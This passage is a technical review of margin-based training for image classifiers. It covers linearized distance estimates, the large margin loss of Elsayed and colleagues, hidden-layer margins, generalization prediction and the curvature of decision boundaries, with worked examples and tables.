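In other cases, the shortcut can increase true margins as well as change the scale. One example is a linear classifier without a constant term, g = w·x, with distances measured in l2. The shortcut moves w in the direction of x, while the exact gradient moves w only along the component of x perpendicular to w. The rest of the shortcut's update changes the length of w but not its direction, so for a small step, both updates turn the boundary by the same amount.

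With several images and layers, the distance grows if the network can raise its gaps most easily by aligning the gradient better with the images. It may not grow if relying more on features that change steeply is easier.

### Why the update rewards larger logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the linearized distance unchanged, but the shortcut loses this property because it holds the denominator fixed. At the point (3, 4) in the two-number example, the gap is 20, the gradient norm is 5 and the distance is 4. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 1.1 raises the gap to 22 and the norm to 5.5, so the distance is still 4. With the denominator fixed at 5, the apparent distance is 22/5 = 4.4. The derivative used in training therefore shows an increase in distance that disappears when the denominator is recomputed.

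The same thing happens at the next step. To see how strong the effect is, suppose a single number s multiplies all the logits. The derivative of the margin penalty with respect to s is

−d/s

under the shortcut, where d is the signed distance, and zero under the exact gradient. Correctly classified images below the target push s up, and misclassified ones push it down. If most images are correct and below the target, s rises.

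With the fixed denominator, gradient descent on the logit scale s alone, for one correctly classified image, makes s grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Under cross-entropy with two classes, s grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the loss flattens quickly once the gap is large. The fixed-denominator loss's push toward larger logits also weakens as s grows, but much more slowly, and it stops only when the image reaches the target distance, which scaling the logits cannot achieve.

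This argument is derived from the formulas and does not establish how large the logits became in any trained network. Elsayed and colleagues discuss the redundancy of scale for linear classifiers, but not how the fixed denominator affects it. Brooks and colleagues criticize the shortcut more generally for not following the appropriate gradient of the loss. They contrast it with a later method by Xu and co-authors that uses a closed-form expression for the gradient of the margin.

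A penalty on large weights directly limits the scale of the logits. The cross-entropy term also limits it as long as some training images are misclassified, because scaling up the logits widens the gap between the wrong class's logit and the correct one's. For a two-class image whose correct logit is 5 below the wrong one, a tenfold increase in scale raises the cross-entropy from about 5 to about 50. Once every training image is classified correctly, scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy too.

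Larger logits can also cause gradient masking, so the shortcut could make a model look more robust without increasing its input margins.

Still, the margin term did more than inflate the logits. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues report a mean estimated distance at the input of about 100 for a model trained with their loss, compared with about 70 for one trained with cross-entropy. The estimate doesn't depend on the logit scale, so larger logits can't explain the increase of roughly 40%. The result is weaker evidence that the true margins grew, because a few images with very small gradients can raise the mean a lot, and the linear estimate may be wrong for many of the others.

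### How large the target was

Elsayed and colleagues set γ to 200 or 1,000 on MNIST and to between 5,000 and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. We need the pixel range to judge these targets, but the paper does not give it. Pixel values commonly range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and input distances are 255 times as large on the second scale.

The set of all possible images is a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Its diagonal is the l2 distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, and no two images can be farther apart than this:

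| Pixel range | Diagonal, MNIST | Diagonal, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 28 | about 55 |
| 0 to 255 | 7,140 | about 14,100 |
| Targets γ | 200 or 1,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 |

With pixels from 0 to 1, every target is far longer than the diagonal of the pixel cube, which is the largest possible l2 distance between two images. No image could have a true l2 margin that large unless the network gave every possible image the same label. The linearized distance can exceed the diagonal because the formula ignores the limits on pixel values. An image could therefore meet the target only if the estimate was badly wrong.

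With pixels from 0 to 255, the MNIST targets are more reasonable, corresponding to l2 distances of about 0.8 and 3.9 on the 0-to-1 scale. Moving every MNIST pixel by the usual l-infinity limit of 0.3 gives an l2 distance of 8.4, more than twice the larger target.

The CIFAR-10 targets are too large whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. Even on the 0-to-255 scale, a target of 20,000 exceeds the largest possible l2 distance between two images. The lowest target, 5,000, corresponds to about 20 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to shift every colour value by about 90 of the 255 steps. By comparison, a change of 8/255 in every value has an l2 size of 1.7 on the 0-to-1 scale.

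Even this lowest target is unrealistic. Suppose two images belong to different classes and both have a true margin of 5,000. No image can be within 5,000 of both, since the network would have to put it in both classes. The two images must therefore be at least 10,000 apart, which is about 70% of the diagonal, or a typical difference of 180 steps in each colour value. Few pairs of photographs differ by that much, so a classifier could not give most CIFAR-10 images such a margin.

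These comparisons are for l2. The targets are even less feasible in l-infinity, where two images can differ by at most 1 or 255, depending on the pixel scale. In l1 the limit is much higher (3,072 for CIFAR-10 images with pixels from 0 to 1), so some of the targets could be feasible. The loss can also apply to hidden layers, where the size of the image cube doesn't limit γ because activations have no fixed range.

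We can also compare the target with the reported distances without knowing the pixel range, if both use the same scale and norm. The mean estimated distance is about 100, which is 2% of the lowest CIFAR-10 target, 5,000. If no distances were negative, at most 2% of the images could have reached that target, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above 100. Misclassified images have negative distances, which loosens this limit slightly. So for nearly all the images included in that mean, the hinge at the input was probably never satisfied. We don't know whether any training image reached its target.

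The reported mean also suggests, but doesn't prove, that Elsayed and colleagues used pixels from 0 to 255. If the mean is an l2 distance and the pixels run from 0 to 1, the average estimate is almost twice the diagonal. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, the mean is about 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the cross-entropy model's mean is about 0.27. Distances of that size are far more plausible for an undefended network.

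### Training when no image reaches the target

If every image is below the target, the outer max(0, ·) in the hinge has no effect. With the maximum over rival classes, the loss for each image is simply

γ − (smallest d_i).

The target is now a constant added to the loss, so its derivative is zero, and raising γ from 5,000 to 20,000 would change the update only through the clipping. With a clip at 25,000, for example, a misclassified image would stop contributing to the gradient at a signed distance of −20,000 if γ were 5,000, and at −5,000 if γ were 20,000.

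With a large target, training pushes up the average estimated distance without giving priority to the images nearest the boundary. An image at distance 10 and another at distance 200 both have a penalty close to 5,000, and increasing either distance by the same amount lowers the loss equally. Raising the second distance by 20 while lowering the first by 10 would therefore reduce the loss, even though it would put the first image on the boundary. A smaller target, such as 50, would drop the second image from the margin term and concentrate training on the first.

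The hinge loss gives a larger penalty to images with smaller margins, as Brooks and colleagues say, but its slope is the same for every margin below the target. They describe how Xu and co-authors replaced the hinge with an exponential function in their later method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, because increasing one image's margin can reduce another's. The slope of that function is exp(−αR), where R is the margin and α is a setting, so images nearer the boundary have more influence.

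The margin term stops rewarding larger logits only when an image reaches the target distance γ. If no image reaches it, then with the fixed denominator, each correctly classified image keeps pushing the logit scale up throughout training. A lower γ would limit this, but it would have to suit the distances the network can reach, which depend on the norm, the pixel range and the layer. The second reviewer asked whether tuning a separate target for each of many layers would take a lot of resources.

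## Margins measured at hidden layers

The large margin loss can penalize small distances to the decision boundary at any layer of a network, not only at the input. A hidden layer represents the image as a list of numbers, called activations, and the layers after it turn these into logits. Those later layers therefore form a classifier with its own decision boundary in the space of activations.

### From the image to the activations

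Let h_ℓ be the activations of layer ℓ, with h_0 = x for the image itself. Replacing x with h_ℓ in the linearized distance gives

d_{i,ℓ} = g_i / (‖∇_{h_ℓ} g_i‖_q + ε).

The logit gap g_i is the same at every layer, but its gradient now measures how fast the gap changes with that layer's activations. Elsayed and colleagues allow a separate target for each layer and sum the layers' penalties, although in their experiments all layers of a network shared one target. Adding layers takes little extra computation because backpropagation from the gap to the input already computes the gradient at each layer.

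Their MNIST network has four hidden layers. They trained some models with the penalty at the input only and others, the all-layer models, with the penalty at all hidden layers and the output. Taken literally, this description means that the all-layer models had no penalty at the input. Their CIFAR-10 network has 58 convolutional layers, and they applied the penalty at five evenly spaced layers, including the input and the output.

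The linear estimate is exact at the last hidden layer. The logits are linear functions of that layer's activations, so the gap has the form w·h + b and the l2 distance is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖₂, as in a support vector machine. But activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the nearest boundary point may have negative coordinates that the layer cannot produce.

At the logits themselves the formula is simpler still. The gap is one logit minus another, so its gradient is 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The l2 norm of this gradient is √2, and the distance is

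gap / √2.

The divisor is 2 for l-infinity distances and 1 for l1 distances. The penalty at the output is therefore an ordinary hinge loss on the logit gap, and it rewards larger logits even if training follows the exact gradient. With the lower MNIST target of 200, the l2 penalty disappears only when every gap reaches 283. At such gaps, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which would cause gradient masking. Elsayed and colleagues do not report how large the gaps became.

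### What a hidden margin implies for the input

A large hidden margin protects the input only if small changes to the image cause small changes to the activations. Suppose the map from input to activations has Lipschitz constant L, so that a change of size s to the image moves the activations by at most Ls. If the true hidden margin is m, the activations must move at least m before the class changes. The image must therefore move at least m/L:

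input margin ≥ m/L.

If the layers up to the hidden layer have a combined Lipschitz constant L, a hidden margin of m = 5 guarantees an input margin of at least 0.5 when L = 10, but only 0.0005 when L = 10,000. The penalty at a hidden layer does not limit L, so it alone guarantees no minimum input margin. Multiplying the individual layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on L, but this product grows quickly. For ten layers with a constant of 3 each, it is 59,049.

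A small hidden margin doesn't prove that the input margin is small, because the nearest boundary point in activation space may be one that no image produces.

There is a similar relation between the linearized distances. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is the gradient at the hidden layer multiplied by the transposed Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. If σ₁ is the Jacobian's largest singular value, meaning the most it stretches any direction, then in l2

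linearized input distance ≥ linearized hidden distance / σ₁.

This needs only the stretch at x rather than a constant for all images, but it compares two estimates and proves nothing about the true margin.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for the last hidden layer. It shows that any perturbation that changes the class has an l2 size of at least

(gap − δ) / (√c · ‖W‖ · σ₁),

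where the gap is the smallest over all rivals, c is the number of classes, ‖W‖ is the largest stretch of the final layer and δ is an assumed limit on the error of the linear approximation. To turn this into a guarantee, someone would have to prove that the error stays below δ all the way to the boundary.

The paper's measurements suggest that σ₁ matters a lot. In a CIFAR-10 network, only 10 to 15 of a possible 3,072 singular values were significantly above zero, so the activations responded strongly to small changes of the image in a few directions and barely responded to most others. As a small MNIST network trained, the distance to a class change grew in the insensitive directions and shrank in the sensitive ones, while the average distance rose. The input margin depends on the shortest distance, so a rising average doesn't imply a more robust network.

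### The rescaling problem

Rescaling weights can increase a hidden margin without changing the classifier's outputs. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the activations between them ten times as large but leaves every logit the same. The gradient of the logit gap with respect to those activations shrinks to a tenth of its former size, so the hidden distance becomes ten times as large.

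Take a network with one input t, one hidden unit and the gap g = 4h − 2:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | h = max(0, t) | h = max(0, 10t) |
| Gap | 4h − 2 | 0.4h − 2 |
| Activation at t = 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gap at t = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden distance | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/0.4 = 5 |
| Lipschitz constant L | 1 | 10 |
| Hidden distance / L | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At t = 1, the original network cannot meet a target margin of 5 in the hidden layer, but the rescaled network meets it exactly. Both networks have their decision boundary at t = 0.5.

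An update that treats the gradient norm as a constant gets no benefit from the compensated rescaling, which leaves the gap unchanged and works only by shrinking the norm. Scaling up only the layers below h raises the gap, so both this update and the exact gradient can increase the hidden distance that way. In a network without biases, scaling those layers so that the activations at h grow tenfold also multiplies the gap by ten and leaves the gradient with respect to h unchanged. The hidden distance therefore grows tenfold, while the input margin stays the same.

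Elsayed and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the margin model had a higher mean distance to the decision boundary than the cross-entropy model at the input, the seventh hidden layer and the output. Larger weights alone could produce the increases at the hidden layer and the output, so the hidden-layer distances need careful interpretation.

### Why the all-layer models did better

Elsayed and colleagues found that their all-layer models outperformed their input-only models in every test. They describe input-only models only for MNIST, where they tested wrong labels, small training sets and adversarial attacks. The result under attack is surprising because attacks change the input, and the input-only loss targets the input's distance to the decision boundary.

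Jiang and colleagues treat the layers up to h as a learned feature extractor and the rest as a classifier, like a support vector machine applied to those features. A margin measured in feature space might be a more useful training signal than one measured in pixel space, because the features have already discarded irrelevant differences between images. The linearized distance estimate may also be more accurate at a hidden layer, since fewer layers remain over which the gradient can change.

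Other explanations do not depend on the quality of the distance. The margin term as a whole may have been stronger in the all-layer MNIST models, which have five penalties instead of the input-only models' one, with the same weight on the cross-entropy. The all-layer models also have a hinge on the logit gap, and larger gaps could make the attacks less effective.

Elsayed and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. Doing so would require models with the penalty at one hidden layer at a time, or an input-only model with five times the penalty weight. Their hinge-loss baseline does test whether a penalty at the output is enough. Of the eight models trained with wrong labels, the four best included all three all-layer models but not the hinge-loss model, so the output penalty probably does not explain that result.

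### Predicting the generalization gap

Jiang and colleagues used hidden-layer distances to predict a trained network's generalization gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 1% to 35%. They also trained 32-layer residual networks, whose shortcut connections let a signal skip layers, using CIFAR-10 for 216 of them and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for 324. To get different gaps, they varied settings such as the width, the weight penalty and the use of altered training images, and trained some of the nine-layer networks with 20% of the labels wrong.

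For each network, they computed linearized l2 distances at the input and three hidden layers for the training images it classified correctly. To remove the effect of rescaling, they divided each layer's distances by the square root of its total variation:

normalized distance = d / √ν, where ν is the sum of the variances of the layer's activations over the training images.

If the activations grow tenfold, the distance and √ν do too, so the factor cancels. Suppose the hidden unit in the example has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three training images. Then √ν is 0.82, and the normalized distance at t = 1 is 0.5/0.82 = 0.61. After rescaling, it is still 5/8.2 = 0.61.

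Five numbers summarize each layer's distances: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit that exclude outliers. A linear regression predicts the generalization gap from the logarithms of the 20 numbers for the four layers. The table gives the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, reduced to allow for the number of predictors.

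| Predictors | Nine-layer, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalized | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalized | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Input only, normalized | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Best single layer, normalized | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Value of the large margin loss at the four layers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The four-layer regression also worked on networks left out of the fit, with R² values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. One regression fitted to all three sets together reached 0.93. A measure that Bartlett and co-authors proposed in 2017, based only on the output margin, reached 0.73 on the nine-layer networks.

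Normalization added at most 0.05, less than the rescaling problem would suggest, possibly because the regression uses logarithms. The difference between the logarithms of two quartiles at the same layer does not depend on the layer's scale, so the regression can cancel much of the scale without normalization. A loss that compares raw distances with a fixed target cannot cancel the scale this way.

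The large margin loss itself was a poor predictor. Its R² on networks left out of the fit was negative in all three sets, so guessing the average gap every time would have been more accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the regression used only 4 numbers from the loss instead of 20. Still, a low loss evidently did not identify the networks that generalized best.

A high R² also doesn't mean that increasing the margins would shrink the gap. In the regression for the nine-layer networks, a larger median distance at the first hidden layer lowers the predicted gap, while a larger third quartile at the same layer raises it. These statistics are correlated, so their individual coefficients are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues also compared a network trained with 20% wrong labels, which had 55.2% test accuracy, to one with 85.1% test accuracy. The more accurate network had larger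 normalized distances at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input.

### Input margins in the directions that matter

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, used a simpler test without regression. They took 550 trained networks, in eight groups, from a public competition on predicting generalization. They ranked the networks in each group by mean margin and compared this ranking with the ranking by test accuracy, using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. They normalized the distances at hidden layers as Jiang and colleagues had.

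| Where they measured the margin | Average correlation | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Input, in selected directions only | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that the network with the larger margin is the more accurate one in about 62% of pairs, compared with 75% for the first hidden layer. But the best layer varies. In one CIFAR-10 group, the correlation was 0.83 for the last hidden layer and 0.58 for the first, while in another group it was 0.11 for the last and 0.80 for the first. Mouton and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which layer will work best.

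The last row of the table is their own measure, the constrained margin. It allows the image to move only along the main directions in which the training images differ from one another, which principal component analysis finds. They kept between 3 and 8 directions per dataset. The linearized version keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions:

constrained distance = g / ‖P∇g‖₂,

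where the rows of P are the chosen directions. In the earlier two-number example, the gap at (3, 4) is 20 and the gradient is (3, 4), so the l2 distance is 4. If only the first number may change, the distance is 20/3 ≈ 6.7. Limiting the directions can only lengthen the distance.

This supports the idea that margins at hidden layers predict generalization better because those layers discard irrelevant directions. When Mouton and colleagues measured distances along lower-ranked directions instead, the correlation fell, and in one group it became negative. The boundary was also much closer along the middle-ranked directions, from about the 100th to the 1,000th. The ordinary input margin may therefore mostly reflect directions that are useful to an attacker but have little to do with classifying new photographs.

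Errors in the linear estimate don't seem to explain why ordinary input margins predict so poorly. Replacing that estimate with a version of DeepFool, which takes repeated steps to the boundary, lowered the average correlation for ordinary margins from 0.24 to 0.09 but raised the correlation for constrained margins from 0.58 to 0.66.

The constrained margin also fails in several groups, where shallow and deep networks follow separate trends, so a margin that indicates high accuracy at one depth may not at another. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) leaves the question of why hidden margins predict generalization better to future work.

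These correlations don't show that training for larger margins improves accuracy on ordinary test images. Mouton and colleagues note that the large margin loss increased margins without a significant gain in test accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues got about 90% test accuracy with cross-entropy, the hinge loss and all three margin models when they trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

### One margin for all layers at once

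Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replaced the separate distances with a single one. Their all-layer margin is the smallest combined perturbation that changes the class when every layer may be perturbed at the same time. If f_i is the function that layer i computes, the perturbed activations are

h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i ‖h_{i−1}‖₂,

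and the margin m is the smallest value of √(‖δ_1‖₂² + … + ‖δ_k‖₂²) for which the network gives a wrong answer. It is zero if the network is already wrong.

Perturbing one layer and leaving the rest alone is a special case, so the all-layer margin is never larger than the margin at any single layer, measured in the same relative units. To first order, the inverse squares of the single-layer distances add up:

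1/m² ≈ 1/d_1² + … + 1/d_k².

If the distances to the decision boundary at two layers are 3 and 4, the all-layer margin is about 2.4, which is smaller than either. A large all-layer margin therefore requires stability at every layer. The large margin loss instead adds up a separate penalty for each layer, so a larger margin at one layer can compensate for a smaller margin at another.

Wei and Ma prove that, with high probability, every network that classifies all n training images correctly has a test error of at most roughly

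(C_1 + … + C_k) / √n · √(average of 1/m²),

where C_i measures the complexity of layer i and grows with its weights. The full statement includes a constant, logarithmic factors and a small extra term. Images with small margins dominate the average. If half the images have a margin of 1 and half have 0.1, the square root is 7.1, close to the value of 10 that would result if every margin were 0.1.

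The proof works because small changes to the layers change m by no more than the combined size of those changes. The layers' complexities therefore add up in the bound. In earlier bounds based on the output margin they multiply, which can make the bound grow exponentially with depth. Like most bounds of this type, the result shows which quantities matter but does not predict a particular network's test error.

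The simple definition is still sensitive to rescaling. If one layer is scaled up tenfold and the next is scaled down tenfold, the same disturbance requires a δ ten times as large at the first layer and a tenth as large at the second. A more general version of the theorem gives each layer its own weight, which can offset this. Wei and Ma's training method avoids the problem by scaling each perturbation to the size of the layer it perturbs.

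That method resembles adversarial training and does not use the linearized distance. At each step, it perturbs the activations of many layers in the direction that raises the cross-entropy, then updates the weights using the perturbed network. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of a 16-layer network from 4.15% to 3.42% with data augmentation and from 9.59% to 6.74% without it. It also helped when 20% of the labels were random. Dropout, which disturbs hidden layers at random, did not bring the same improvement, so the direction of the perturbation seems to matter. Each error is the lowest validation error during a single run, which makes small differences uncertain.

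Wei and Ma also tested directly whether hidden layers help robust training, by comparing the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which perturbs only the input, with a version that perturbs the input and the hidden layers together. Under 50 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, perturbing both reduced the error from 48.75% to 45.94% for the 16-layer network and from 45.47% to 42.38% for a 28-layer one. This is better evidence that hidden layers help than the MNIST comparison, because both versions train against attacks on the input. However, PGD was the only attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the gain.

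## How far the linear estimate holds in trained networks

The linearized distance depends only on the gap and its gradient at the data point, so it can be wrong in a deep network. The gap may fall faster or more slowly on the way to the boundary than it does at the data point. The boundary may also bend, so that its nearest point does not lie in the direction of steepest descent.

### Uneven slopes and bent boundaries

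When the input is a single number x, the boundary consists of separate points and cannot bend, so any error comes from a change in slope.

| Gap g | Point x | Value of g | Steepness at x | Linearized distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x² | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 − x² | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |
| tanh(5x) | 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.133 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| x² − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

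For 1 − x², the steepness grows from 1 at x = 0.5 to 2 at the boundary, x = 1. Its average over that stretch is 1.5, and 0.75/1.5 gives the correct distance, 0.5. At x = 0.1, near the flat top of the curve, the estimate is more than five times too large.

The function tanh(5x) is steep near its only boundary point, x = 0, and levels off, or saturates, on both sides. Even with a boundary this simple, the linearized distance, sinh(10x)/10, is 18% too large at x = 0.1 and about 15 times the true distance at x = 0.5.

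In the last row, the estimate is too small rather than too large, because the slope of x² − 1 falls from 4 at x = 2 to 2 at the boundary, x = 1.

With two or more inputs the boundary can curve, but a curved boundary does not always make the estimate wrong. Let r be the distance of a point from the origin. The gaps 1 − r² and 1 − r have the same boundary, a circle of radius 1. At r = 0.5, the estimate from 1 − r² is 0.75, as in the table, while the estimate from 1 − r is 0.5, the true distance. The estimate from 1 − r is exact everywhere except at the centre, because 1 − r changes at a constant rate along the shortest line from the point to the circle.

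A curved boundary causes an error when its nearest point lies to the side of the gradient direction. For example, the gap g = 1 − 2a² − b has gradient (0, −1) at the point (0, 0), where the estimate is 1. Moving 1 unit along b reaches the boundary, with the gap falling at a constant rate. But the boundary curves down around the starting point, and its nearest points, at about (±0.61, 0.25), are only 0.66 away.

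Bending alone can make the estimate too large but not too small. If the slope stays constant along the linear step, the step ends on the boundary, so the true distance is at most the step's length. The estimate is too small only if the slope weakens along the step, as it does for x² − 1.

### A correction for curvature

A limit on how fast the slope can change turns the estimate into a lower bound. Suppose that the second derivative of the gap, in every direction and at every point nearby, lies between −M and M. After a move of length t in any direction, measured in l2, the gap is then at least

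g − ‖∇g‖t − Mt²/2,

where g and ∇g are the values at the starting point. No path can reach the boundary while this expression is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for t gives

distance ≥ (−‖∇g‖ + √(‖∇g‖² + 2Mg)) / M.

For 1 − x², M is 2. The formula gives (−1 + √(1 + 3))/2 = 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.9 at x = 0.1. Both are exact, because this gap bends downward at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. For x² − 1 at x = 2, the bound is 0.65, which is safe but lower than the true distance of 1. For tanh(5x), whose second derivative never exceeds about 19.2 in size, the bound at x = 0.5 is 0.31. This is a little low, since the true distance is 0.5, but the linear estimate of 7.4 is far too high.

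When M is small, the correction shortens the linear estimate by a fraction of about

Mg / (2‖∇g‖²).

For 1 − x² at x = 0.9, this fraction is 6%, close to the actual error. It grows with the gap and shrinks with the square of the gradient norm. For a given M, the correction is therefore largest for images with a large gap and a small gradient, which are the images that appear safest by linearized distance.

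In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derived the same expression for the loss, replacing the gap with the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, and M with the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels). They also derived an upper bound, which replaces the gradient norm with the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

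Their theorem assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image, so it does not guarantee any distance for a real network. The loss can also curve where the logit gap is linear. For example, if a linear two-class classifier has a gap of 5 with a gradient norm of 1, the boundary is 5 away. The cross-entropy is almost flat there but has to rise by 0.69 to change the prediction, and dividing that rise by the gradient norm of the cross-entropy gives an estimated distance of 103. The curvature of the loss therefore reflects both the nonlinearity of the network and the saturation of softmax.

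### Networks that are linear in pieces

The second derivative of a ReLU network's gap is zero at almost every input. Setting M to zero would make the correction vanish and suggest that the linear estimate is exact. It isn't, because the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Two gaps with a single input t, both measured from t = 0, show the effect:

- For g = 2 − t − 3·max(0, t − 0.5), the steepness is 1 at first and 4 beyond t = 0.5. The estimate is 2, and the true distance is 0.875.
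- For g = 1.25 − t + 3·max(0, 0.25 − t), the steepness is 4 at first and 1 beyond t = 0.25. The estimate is 0.5, and the true distance is 1.25.

In a deep network, a path from an image to the boundary may cross many such edges. What matters is how much the gradient changes over a distance comparable to the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimated curvature from the difference between two gradients,

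(∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where ℓ is the loss, z is a direction and h is a step of finite size. A larger h takes in more of the edges around the image. Another solution is to replace the ReLUs with smoother units before training, so that ordinary second derivatives carry information.

### How much the boundary bends

Early measurements of distances to the boundary in random subspaces suggested that the boundaries of trained networks are nearly flat (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016, *Robustness of classifiers*). If the boundary is flat and a perturbation may use only m random directions out of d, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. With 1% of the directions, it should be about ten times as long.

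They compared this prediction with distances found by a search similar to DeepFool, using 1,000 images for each of four networks. Two were small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two were larger networks trained on ImageNet. In subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case. The ratio varied more between individual images, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for MNIST in the smallest subspaces.

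This is good evidence that the boundary is flat in most directions, but little evidence that the linearized distance is accurate. For example, a network whose gap is tanh(5a), where a is one coordinate of the input, would pass the subspace test because its boundary at a = 0 is perfectly flat, yet its linearized distance at a = 0.5 would be 15 times too large. The averages could also miss a few directions in which the boundary bends strongly, because a random subspace contains only a small part of any particular direction.

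In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two CIFAR-10 networks, at the nearest boundary point they could find for each of 1,000 images. A principal curvature is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary along a given direction, and its sign shows which way the boundary bends. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, but a few were large, so the boundary bends sharply in a few directions.

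The strongly curved directions were partly shared across images. The researchers combined those from 100 training images into a 200-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. On average, a minimal adversarial perturbation had 64% of its length in this subspace for one network and 60% for the other, compared with 25% for random noise. So attacks tend to use the curved directions, even though the boundary is flat in most directions.

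Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took more detailed measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, comparing two 50-layer CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, with an l2 limit of 0.5. Both used exponential linear units, a smoother alternative to ReLUs. For each of 50 test images, they searched for ten mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible, then computed all the principal curvatures at the boundary points they found.

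Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near these adversarial points than at points between two test images, and more curved within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the effect was larger in adversarial directions than in random ones. A smaller check on ten images with a wider, 70-layer architecture gave similar results.

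The same search also gives evidence that the boundary curves over longer distances. For each of 100 test images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that led to a different class. If the boundary with each of the nine rival classes were flat, an exact search could find at most nine such directions, because any direction perpendicular to those nine would run parallel to every boundary. Their search was approximate, which could account for some of the extra directions, but 50 is hard to explain unless the boundary curves around the image.

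#### The sign of the curvature

Paiton and colleagues found that the average curvature of the boundary near an image tended to be negative in networks with ordinary training. In their convention, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image. Some of this bias probably comes from choosing the nearest boundary point. If the boundary bends around the image with a radius of curvature smaller than its distance from the image, another boundary point must be nearer. This limits how sharply the boundary can bend around the image at the nearest point, but not how sharply it can bend away. For example, the boundary of the gap 1 − 2a² − b has a radius of 0.25 at (0, 1), which is 1 unit from the starting point, so (0, 1) isn't the nearest point.

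The 2017 measurements of Fawzi and colleagues also have a negative bias, but the two results may not agree because their sign conventions may be opposite. If the image's own class comes first in the difference of scores, the 2017 formula gives a negative value for a boundary that bends around the image.

#### A dispute over the formula

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier papers used wrong formulas for these curvatures. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis doesn't scale the gradient to length 1, and its average error reached 150,000 on a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions. Their own formula was exact up to rounding.

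Their criticism of a second formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and co-authors, is less convincing. The formula's average error was 1/(nr) in every test, where n is the number of dimensions and r is the radius. A list of n curvatures would produce exactly this error if one were a superfluous zero and the rest were correct. An n-by-n matrix has n eigenvalues, but a boundary of n − 1 dimensions has only n − 1 curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and leaving it out would correct the result.

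This affects how far we can trust the 2017 measurements. Fawzi and colleagues write the projection with an unscaled gradient, as in the thesis, but describe it as a projection onto the boundary's tangent plane, which requires a gradient of length 1. They also discard zero eigenvalues. If their code scaled the gradient to length 1, their curvatures are correct apart from the choice of sign.

### How the training objective shapes the gap

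A flat boundary with a saturating gap can arise from training, and Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that the choice of loss can determine whether it does. They consider two equally common classes whose examples are normally distributed around separate centres, with the same variance for both classes and in every direction. The best boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Let s be the signed distance from that plane, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by the variance.

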